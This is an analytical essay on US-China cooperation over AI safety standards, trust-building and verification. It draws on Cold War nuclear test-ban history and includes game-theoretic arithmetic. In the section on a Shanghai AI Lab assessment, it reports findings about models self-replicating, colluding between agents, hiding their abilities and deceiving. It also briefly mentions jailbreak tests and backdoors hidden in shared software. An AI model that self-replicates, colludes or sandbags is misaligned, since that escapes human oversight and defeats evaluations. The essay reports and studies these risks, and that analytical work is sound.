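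MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts from the two sides first discuss cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They do not want the talks to aim for "even shared norms", and they would postpone discussion of red lines until the two sides had restored a minimum of trust.

Exchange without bargaining works well where one method is better than the others. If American experts find a more reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, Chinese experts can adopt it without any agreement. Exchange alone works less well where several answers would do but both sides need the same one, so the two governments have to bargain. No experiment can show, for example, whether an incident becomes serious enough to report at three affected hospitals or at ten. If each government explains its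 own threshold and keeps it, one may send a warning that the other doesn't regard as urgent, or wait for a warning that never comes.

Daniel Castro's proposal goes further. According to a summary by ITIF, the Washington technology think tank where he works, he believes the two countries can cooperate on research, incident reporting and *red-team testing*, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. A joint red-team test could show each side how the other's experts work, but the governments could reduce that risk by testing an old model or one that anybody can download.

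States could also use common tests but keep the findings private. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects governments to classify some evaluations while scientists standardise others for open use. Each state can benefit without seeing the other's findings, because a good test may lead the rival to fix a dangerous model. However, neither state can be sure the other ran the test. Before using it privately on their newest systems, they could at least check that both know how to run it by testing the same public model and comparing scores.

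Some American proposals would tie a definition of safety concerns to a slowdown. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and that they explore pacing. An American might see these as separate recommendations, but a Chinese official who already suspects that pacing is meant to preserve an American lead could reasonably ask whether the definition is meant to justify a slowdown.

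### Where the two countries already agree

Joint standards are easier to negotiate when both sides have already published similar positions. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. They marked each passage on a risk or a way of governing it, then graded how closely the two countries agreed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak.

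Transparency towards users was one of the areas of strong overlap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "transparency" to mean how much information about an AI system and its outputs is available to a user. A Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. This overlap is a useful starting point for talks, but the two governments would still have to decide what developers must disclose and to whom.

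The study has important limits. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American evidence came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. They had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, although the number of passages was closer to even. Two of the researchers graded each case and discussed their disagreements, but they didn't calculate a formal measure of agreement. The result is more convincing, though, because the team deliberately left out international declarations and used documents that governments had written for their own citizens rather than to please each other.

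More recent rules contain some of the same numbers. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law, a Chinese safety framework and a draft American bill all use a threshold of about 10²⁶ computing operations in training to help identify the most advanced models. New York's law on frontier AI requires companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. Rival governments can accept a number already used in several countries more easily than a new one, because neither has to admit that it adopted the other's idea.

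A threshold based on computing power can favour one side even if it applies equally to both countries. American export controls leave Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips, so the threshold would probably cover more American models than Chinese ones. If Chinese developers reached similar capabilities with less computing power, it would miss some of the systems it was meant to cover. GCSP recommends combining computing power with demonstrated capabilities, which would help, but the two governments would then need to agree on how to measure capabilities.

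Familiar words can also hide disagreements. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which came out of a long unofficial dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. In general Chinese usage, the phrase can mean either that a machine no longer follows its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer direct it. An agent that breaks into a website against its instructions, but stops when an engineer switches it off, is out of control in the first sense but not the second. Governments that use the phrase differently could disagree about whether such a case requires a warning.

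Qi Haotian (祁), a scholar at Peking University, gives a theoretical reason to care about definitions. His *超越二元论* (2025) sorts relationships between states over AI by how high a risk is and how easily states can identify it. Military uses and critical infrastructure tend to carry higher risks than commercial uses. Technical faults are usually easier to identify than complex interactions and slow, indirect effects. Depending on the combination, states may regulate the risk, develop the technology together, compete or keep cautiously apart. If Qi is right, a common test could change a relationship by making a risk easier to identify. He also argues that states that disagree about the size of a risk will differ in their willingness to cooperate, and a common test would not remove that difficulty.

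### What joint tests have required

Friendly governments have already tried testing models together, and even they found it difficult to make their results comparable. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when given a source text. The exercise did not require any government to reveal what its own most advanced models could do.

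*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a larger exercise that Singapore led in early 2025. Participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and another language model both judged the answers.

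The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and how much they varied depended on the kind of harm. When the participants compared the automated judge with the human reviewers, its reliability also varied. Sharing a list of questions was evidently not enough to make the tests comparable, and the participants concluded that future tests would need translations suited to each culture, more thoroughly checked instructions for the automated judge and clearer guidelines for the people marking answers.

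A joint standard between rivals would have to specify who or what judges the answers, as well as the questions. Suppose a model fails if more than 5 percent of its answers are harmful. Out of 1,000 answers, human reviewers count 60 as harmful and an automated judge counts 40. The model fails with the reviewers, at 6 percent, and passes with the automated judge, at 4 percent. A government that wanted to protect its companies could choose the more lenient judge and still say truthfully that it had used the common questions.

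The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Methods for testing agents were so new that the participants focused more on problems with the tests than on how well the models did. A standard for agents would therefore have been premature in 2025, but the participants could already work together on the methods.

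China took part in none of these exercises, and MacCarthy and Schonander regret its exclusion from the network. The published lists of participants for the two 2025 exercises do not name the United States either. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The exercises give supporters of joint standards a method that rivals could copy, but they are weak evidence that rivals would do so, because the participants trusted one another, had no reason to manipulate the results and were testing models whose scores did not embarrass any of their governments.

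### Fears about the other side's standards

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting, evaluation methods and red-team testing. But AI Safety in China quotes her as saying that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also worries that governments could cite AI security to restrict ordinary civilian AI, open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. Li Yan likewise warns against turning technical and safety standards into weapons for rival blocs. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

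These objections concern who writes the rules and what the rules are for, so American negotiators could answer some of them by drafting a common test jointly with Chinese experts and applying it equally to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep pressure over open models out of the talks, because China would see it as an indirect attempt to hold back its AI industry. This has a drawback, since developers cannot easily maintain safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. The two sides could still test whether safeguards survive such changes and let each government decide how to respond.

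MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records President Xi's call for "a consensus-based global governance framework", and Cai wants developing countries to help make the rules. Wider participation might make a standard look less like an American imposition, though involving more governments could slow the bargaining. The United States and China could agree on a test first and then offer it to others, but Cai also objects to a closed club of a few technological powers.

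Americans, in turn, fear that Chinese companies will write standards to suit themselves. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. During Trump's first term, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, the government positioned NIST to compete with China in international standards bodies. The commercial stakes can be high. A company whose patented technology becomes part of a telephone standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it, and its rivals may have to redesign their products.

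A safety test usually creates less of this kind of advantage, because laboratories can run a set of questions about pathogens without licensing a Chinese company's technology. A test can still favour some products. If it included the political content rules in China's domestic safety requirements, Chinese companies would pass it more easily and American companies would find it unacceptable. Limiting tests to dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks would avoid most of that problem.

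Staying out of standards talks would not protect American companies. Krasner argues that deciding who takes part is a form of power, and that a country that withdraws leaves its rivals to write the rules. The Biden administration created exemptions from its restrictions so that American companies could work with Chinese ones on standards.

A harder objection is that whoever writes a test knows what it misses. Chinese or American developers could train a model to pass the shared questions while it remained dangerous in other ways. Each government could guard against this by keeping a second set of questions secret and using it to test any of the rival's models it can obtain. This is easy with the many Chinese models that anyone can download, but much harder with closed American ones.

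## The case for early results as a way to build trust

A shared test is little use unless each government believes the other will run it. Supporters of early results think governments can learn this only from experience. They want the two sides to complete a small, visible project soon after talks begin, such as a joint test of a public model, and then attempt a harder one.

An early result can show that a method works, for example if American and Chinese laboratories put the same questions to the same model and get nearly the same score. It can also show that the other side keeps its word, for example if a government that promised to report serious incidents reports one that embarrasses it. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, because laboratories that get matching scores on a public model may still not test their own unreleased models, and a government may run a test as promised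 that misses the danger.

The American and Chinese militaries have a direct telephone line for use in a crisis. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on it. According to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Setting up a line that both sides could use had not proved that they would use it in a crisis.

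### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out how one state could begin when neither trusts the other. He described the method, "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). It works roughly like this:

1. The state announces that it wants to reduce tension and will take a series of steps to do so.
2. It announces each step in advance and invites the rival to respond with one of its own, but does not make the step depend on a response.
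3. It takes the step on schedule, in a way the rival can check, and keeps taking small steps for some time even if the rival does nothing.
4. If the rival responds, the state takes larger risks. If the rival tries to exploit a step, the state resists firmly.
5. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself and retaliate.

Because the early steps are unconditional, either side can act before the two agree on terms. Osgood also expected a long series of kept promises to be harder to dismiss as a trick than a single one. A government that applied his method to AI might publish test results for an old model, then invite foreign experts to watch a test of a current one, and later tell its rival about a failure in an unreleased system.

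The Soviet Union tried something similar in August 1985, when it stopped testing nuclear weapons and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after 19 months (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). Other countries could check the halt with seismometers. But from 1984 to 1987 the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions, against 62 by the United States, so a suspicious American official could reasonably have concluded that the Soviet Union had given up very little.

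### Why a step has to cost something

The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why that official's suspicion matters. In his model of reassurance, set out in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with its rival than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Neither state knows which kind the other is. They deal with each other twice, with more at stake the second time, so each state's conduct the first time is a clue to how it will act the second. But an untrustworthy state may behave well at first in order to be trusted later. A gesture therefore separates the two kinds only if it requires a sacrifice that a trustworthy state would accept and an untrustworthy one would not.

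The earlier stag hunt shows roughly how much that is. A state that thinks disaster would be three times as bad as victory would be good is trustworthy in Kydd's sense. It gets 0.5 if its rival trusts it and both hold back, and −0.375 if distrust leads both to race, so its rival's trust is worth 0.875 to it. A state that thinks disaster would be only twice as bad is untrustworthy. It gets 0.55 if it races while a trusting rival holds back, and −0.125 if both race, so trust is worth 0.675 to it. If making a gesture that would fully convince the rival lowers a state's payoff by 0.75, only the trustworthy state will make it. If the loss is 0.6, both will, so the rival will learn nothing from the gesture.

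A cost of 0.75 is enormous, since it equals three quarters of the prize for winning the race. This is a serious problem for Osgood's method, because the first steps a cautious government is willing to take may be the same ones an untrustworthy government would take.

Openness can signal trustworthiness with a much smaller sacrifice, because it harms a cheat more than an honest state. Suppose that either state would lose secrets worth 0.1 by letting foreign experts inspect a laboratory. The trustworthy state has nothing else to hide, so it accepts. The untrustworthy state is secretly racing, and if the visitors have a 90 percent chance of finding out, its expected gain from being trusted falls from 0.675 to about 0.07. That is less than the 0.1 it would lose from the visit, so it refuses. But if the visitors had only a 50 percent chance of finding out, it would let them in. A visit can therefore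 reveal whether a state is trustworthy only if the inspectors' methods are good enough.

### How far one act should change a government's mind

Governments usually have to judge how much to learn from acts that trustworthy states are somewhat more likely to perform than untrustworthy ones, because they rarely see an act that only a trustworthy state would perform. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. It believes that a trustworthy state would admit inspectors 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 40 percent of the time.

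Imagine 100 rivals that fit this description. Thirty are trustworthy, and 27 of them perform the act. Of the 70 untrustworthy ones, 28 do. So of the 55 rivals that perform it, 27 are trustworthy, and a government that sees the act should raise its trust to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 = 49 percent

If untrustworthy states would perform the act 80 percent of the time, 56 of them do, and the figure is 27 out of 83, or about 33 percent. A refusal is informative too:

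| How often untrustworthy states perform the act | Trust if the rival performs it | Trust if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 49 percent | 7 percent |
| 80 percent | 33 percent | 18 percent |

In the earlier stag hunt, a state should hold back if it sees at least about a 43 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. If trustworthy rivals hold back and untrustworthy ones race, only the more informative act raises trust enough to meet that threshold. To raise trust from 30 percent to the threshold, an act must be at least 1.75 times as likely to come from a trustworthy state as from an untrustworthy one.

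Some supporters of early results hope that many small successes will add up. On these figures, five of the weaker acts would raise trust to just over 43 percent, but only if each was independent evidence. A state that would sign one harmless document to look good would probably sign the next for the same reason, so the second signature adds much less trust than the first.

The table also shows a risk in proposing an informative act. If the rival refuses, trust falls from 30 percent to 7 percent, a larger change than the rise if it accepts. A rival may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets, and a government that overlooks this will underestimate how often trustworthy states refuse. When trust starts very low, even a good result may not be enough, since the more informative act raises trust of 10 percent only to 20 percent.

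### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The fullest historical test of whether early results build trust between hostile powers comes from the late Cold War. In 1974, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years.

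To check compliance, the United States estimated the *yield*, or energy, of each Soviet explosion from the strength of the seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

The correction matters because the hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. In 1965, the Nevada formula had led Americans to estimate an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

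In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed correcting. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made honest tests near the limit more likely to look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the incorrect claims of cheating on the failure to account properly for geology.

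Officials considered the estimates accurate only to within a factor of two, allowing for both random error and doubt about the right correction. For a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half would be above the limit. The United States could not tell whether its rival was complying because its method was not accurate enough.

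Better measurements could help. Van der Vink and Paine explain that combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to 2^(1/√3), or a factor of about 1.5. Some of the waves these methods use are easier to record from stations inside the country that conducts the test.

On 28 May 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). In July, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported, American scientists placed about a dozen seismic devices in the hills of Kazakhstan, at the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear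 test site. NRDC planned to replace them with instruments 300 feet underground that could detect explosions of a few tons, and expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

The American side of the exchange went less smoothly. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring method. NRDC went ahead without the visits.

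Americans learned something about Soviet intentions from the project, since a government that planned to cheat would have been less willing to admit foreign instruments. But the Soviet Union was not testing when the instruments arrived, so they could not detect a breach of the limit. It also wanted a test ban, which gave it a reason to look open. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the stations were. The explosions provided good evidence about the method, but little about whether Soviet leaders would honour a limit that they wanted to break.

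The visible result had some effect on American politics. NRDC says that moderate members of Congress saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes were changing, and that this led the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC was not a neutral judge of its own influence, and Congress dropped the measure two months later. The administration's position did not change. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that a government agency install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union, and the White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

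### Two explosions and two ways of measuring them

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials called this a direct measurement and claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But the estimate also depends on the surrounding rock and on knowing exactly where the cable is. Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the cable's distance from the device can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

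In 1987 specialists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva who were negotiating how to verify the treaty. They decided to try the methods on real explosions. The two governments signed an agreement for this *Joint Verification Experiment* in May 1988. Each then let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada on 17 August and near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

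At the Nevada test, according to press reports, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. TASS pointed out that, by the American method, the United States had violated the treaty. The readings were compatible, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test could register anywhere from about 108 to 182 kilotons.

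The experiment therefore produced decent evidence that both methods worked, although one test could not establish which was better. The seismic method gained further support when a Soviet journal later published the yields of past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded a suitable type of wave for four of them, and all four measurements were within the same factor of 1.3. The US government refused to release the yield it had obtained for the Soviet test in the experiment, so outside scientists could not use what should have been some of the best evidence.

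In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty. It gave each side the right to measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons, using both a cable close to the explosion and seismic stations inside the testing country. It also allowed inspectors at tests above 35 kilotons. The US Senate consented unanimously that September, and the treaty took effect in December.

By then American experts had lowered their estimates of the yields of earlier Soviet tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) attributes this to better knowledge of the geology, new ways of analysing the data and calibration against on-site measurements. These improvements produced belated evidence that the Soviet Union had largely kept its word. The committee could now rule out any major Soviet violation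 since 1976, though it could not rule out a few slight ones.

### Whether the politics came first

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of the 1988 experiment led to ratification. In a Russian history, Amramina and Pilipenko make a similar claim for the NRDC project, writing that scientists achieved what politicians could not.

The order of events casts doubt on both accounts. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed. President Reagan had invited Soviet experts to watch CORRTEX in Nevada in April 1986, before NRDC signed its agreement, so the private project cannot have given him the idea. In the same years the Soviet Union signed a treaty that obliged it to destroy more missiles than the United States, left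 Afghanistan and cut its conventional forces. One measured explosion was a minor signal compared with these concessions, which Kydd regards as the main reason Western leaders came to trust Gorbachev.

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that verification was never the real obstacle. The United States proposed a seismic station at the Russian city of Obninsk in 1979, then withdrew the offer after the Soviets accepted it. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing and used doubts about measurement to put off a complete ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose because it requires a hole close to an explosion known about in advance, so it cannot catch a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that his government had gone along with the method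 partly to avoid offending the Americans while it pursued larger arms agreements.

This explanation accounts better for why the experiment took place than for what happened next. Two governments that wanted an agreement still had to decide how to measure an explosion, and for that they needed to know how seismic waves travel under Kazakhstan. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence had suggested them. The change of president may have contributed, and the better data very probably did too. The 1988 experiment is therefore strong evidence that an early result can help governments reach an agreement when they already want one, but only weak evidence that it can persuade them to seek one.

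The experiment also had effects its designers had not planned. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Participants have an obvious reason to value such friendships, but these proved useful when Mikhailov later became Russia's first minister of atomic energy and protected his scientists' work with the Americans, as Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* recounts. The private seismic project also grew, and by the early 1990s American and Russian scientists were installing a network of about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union.

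### What the unofficial AI dialogues have produced

American and Chinese AI experts have met without their governments for years, in what diplomats call *Track II* dialogues. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. The longest-running appears to be the one between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019. It has held 12 rounds, according to Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Its most tangible product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026.

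The glossary is evidence that experts from the two countries can explain their terms to each other precisely. It is very weak evidence that either government can be trusted, because a government that meant to race in secret would have no reason to stop scholars from defining words. Li notes that the dialogue survived a pandemic, a trade war and a crisis over Taiwan, and attributes this partly to private funding. But if the talks can continue without either government's support, their survival is little evidence of what either government wants. Li also finds no mechanism for bringing the definitions into the American standards institute's work.

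The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. They put their reputations behind the statement, so it is fairly good evidence of what they believe. Li points out that some of them advise their governments, but they cannot order a company to stop at a red line, and the statement set out no steps that one government could take and the other could check.

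A Chinese laboratory has begun to check whether models are approaching such lines. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 American and Chinese models. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception and self-replication. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's own findings.

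Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 422* that the findings "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories and that the list of risks is almost the same as the one American companies use. He did not claim that the two sides had obtained matching scores. He thought two of the tests were poorly constructed. One, meant to detect dishonesty, seemed mostly to measure flattery, and the other, meant to detect models that hide their abilities, seemed to measure how well they follow instructions. Some of the agreement was to be expected, since the Chinese researchers borrowed an experimental design from Anthropic and the American group Redwood Research. Similar findings from similar tests are useful, but less so than if two laboratories had independently reached the same answer.

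The assessment is more informative about the researchers' candour. They reported that Alibaba's Qwen models posed the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-replication and that secret cooperation between AI agents was most common with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. A laboratory that cared only about China's image would have been less likely to publish these findings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later version of the assessment, again includes tests for self-replication.

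The laboratory also has closer ties to the government than a group of university scholars would. The Chinese government backs it, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety group in the national standards committee, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Still, publishing the results did not require any Chinese company to delay a model, so a government that intended to race could have allowed it. Publication is therefore probably closer to the act that untrustworthy states perform 80 percent of the time than to the one they perform 40 percent of the time.

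Clark summed up the report under the headline that China cares about the same safety risks as "us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against that conclusion. Seventeen Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of them then helped write a national standard that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. When the project's researchers asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and the third promoted government initiatives. Chinese regulators may consider a model that gives such answers safe.

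Clark and his critics are partly talking about different people. Clark was describing a group of researchers, and he noticed that their report left out the political tests that many Chinese companies run. China Media Project was describing the rules that companies must follow. An American government would be wrong to assume the state shares the researchers' priorities, but the political content of Chinese rules does not make the researchers' findings about self-replication less reliable.

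None of these products closely resembles the 1986 stations. NRDC's instruments would have recorded any large explosion whether or not Soviet leaders wanted them to, whereas the people who write a glossary, a joint statement or a laboratory report choose what goes into it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let the other side's experts test a model that its owner had not selected for the purpose.

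People with experience of official talks are cautious about what further talks could achieve. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of producing a useful dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is tiny, and Kimmel drew most of the respondents from his own contacts. But if experience explains the gap, people who have only seen unofficial talks may be expecting governments to behave as scholars do.

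Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical, much as van der Vink and Paine thought about nuclear testing. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting and suggests that they name emergency contact points for AI as a first confidence-building measure. Naming an official takes almost no effort, so it would prove little about either side's intentions. Governments would learn more the first time one of them had a serious accident and had to decide whether to call the other.

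### Why easy agreements may say little about hard ones

A dialogue can produce one success after another without bringing its members closer to a difficult agreement. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes the general argument. Other scholars had observed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. The paper replies that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. It measures the *depth* of an agreement by how much the agreement changes what states would otherwise have done. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state can usually gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it.

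Suppose each state loses 0.2 a year by complying with an easy agreement and gains 1 a year from its rival's compliance. If a state cheats, its rival notices after a year and stops complying for good. Over five years, a state that complies gets 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4, and one that cheats gets 1. Now suppose a deeper agreement raises the yearly loss to 5 and the yearly gain to 6. If both states comply for five years, each gets 5 × (6 − 5) = 5, which is more than under the easy agreement. But a state that cheats gets 6 in the first year and nothing afterwards, which is more than it would get by complying, so the same two states would keep the easy agreement and break the deeper one.

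The 150-kiloton limit was an easy agreement in this sense. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger weapons. The director of one American weapons laboratory later testified that the laboratory had used the time to get the data it needed for its new warheads. Soviet compliance with the limit was therefore poor evidence that the Soviet Union would keep a complete test ban.

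Success with the easy agreement also did not lead quickly to the hard one. When the Bush administration sent the treaty to the Senate in 1990, it said it would consider further limits only after an unspecified period of implementation. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, because Congress imposed a moratorium. In the meantime, officials who opposed a ban could point to the new protocol as progress. A government today could likewise point to a joint AI test as progress while avoiding any discussion of limits.

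Supporters of early results can fairly reply that an early project that improves detection methods can make a hard agreement possible, even if it reveals nothing about anyone's character. In the example, the deep agreement fails because cheating goes unnoticed for a year. If better methods cut that to six months, cheating yields only 3 while honesty still yields 5, so honesty becomes the better choice. The 1990 protocol worked partly in this way. The Senate committee judged that hiding a 300-kiloton test in an underground cavity would now take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with a continuing risk of discovery.

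The case for early results is weaker on trust, because it depends on choosing the right result. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states will both sign a statement of shared concern, but they may respond differently to a request that could expose cheating. For instance, each government could let the other's experts pick one of a laboratory's four most recent models at short notice and watch the laboratory test it. If the laboratory were hiding faults in three of the four, the experts would have a three-in-four chance of picking a faulty one, though they would still need a test good enough to find the fault. An honest laboratory would have less to fear, but it would have to let foreigners near its newest work, and its government might refuse for that reason alone.

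## Whether sharing safety research strengthens the rival

A laboratory may refuse to let foreign experts watch its tests even if it has no faults to hide, because the visitors could learn how to build a better model. In the ledger, this worry appears as the rival's relative gain (*G*) and the harm from leaked knowledge (*K*). Sceptics expect at least one of these to be large in any serious technical exchange. Sheehan and the supporters of joint standards think governments can keep both small by choosing topics carefully.

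Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of AI safety research rival states could safely do together. They rated four kinds against four risks of cooperating.

### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might also help the rival specifically, either through the results or through knowledge and equipment the rival gains during the work. In the security formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a state's security falls by ψ times any rise in its rival's capability. An advance that helps both states equally therefore makes each more secure as long as ψ is below one. But if a state gives away a technique it already has, only the rival's capability rises, and the giver becomes less secure. Even a shared advance can be harmful, since more capable AI may be more dangerous no matter who has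 it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this could be a reason for a state not to do some research even alone.

Cooperation can also expose secrets about other technology. For example, researchers may need to know a country's digital infrastructure in detail to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it. A hostile partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing computers lent by the other side for the research.

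In the ratings below, *infrastructure* means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and *evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: they confirm claims about a system and do not improve it | Minimal: the states can check only properties that both already know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into hardware may require details of that hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor, though open-source development helps to expose it |
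| Shared protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the states can keep to what both know | Minimal: the states can leave out sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though a state may bend the standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools can also help to build stronger models | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools for its own projects, though its partners might notice | Moderate: a state may have to describe systems it already has | Moderate: partners can misuse shared computers or tamper with shared software |
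| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: they may include ways to draw out a model's full abilities, but direct work on capability does far more | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those methods | Moderate: tests for weapons or cyberattacks need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give a rival access to a model, though it would probably not abuse this unnoticed |

Verification mechanisms are relatively safe to cooperate on because they can answer a narrow question without revealing much else. For example, an inspector who asks whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset that both sides already have will learn only yes or no, whereas asking what data the model was trained on would reveal something new. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of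 a fixed resolution, so that each knew in advance how much the others could see. But some methods are less predictable. A mathematical proof that a system meets its specification could reveal properties that its own developers did not know about, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its security measures.

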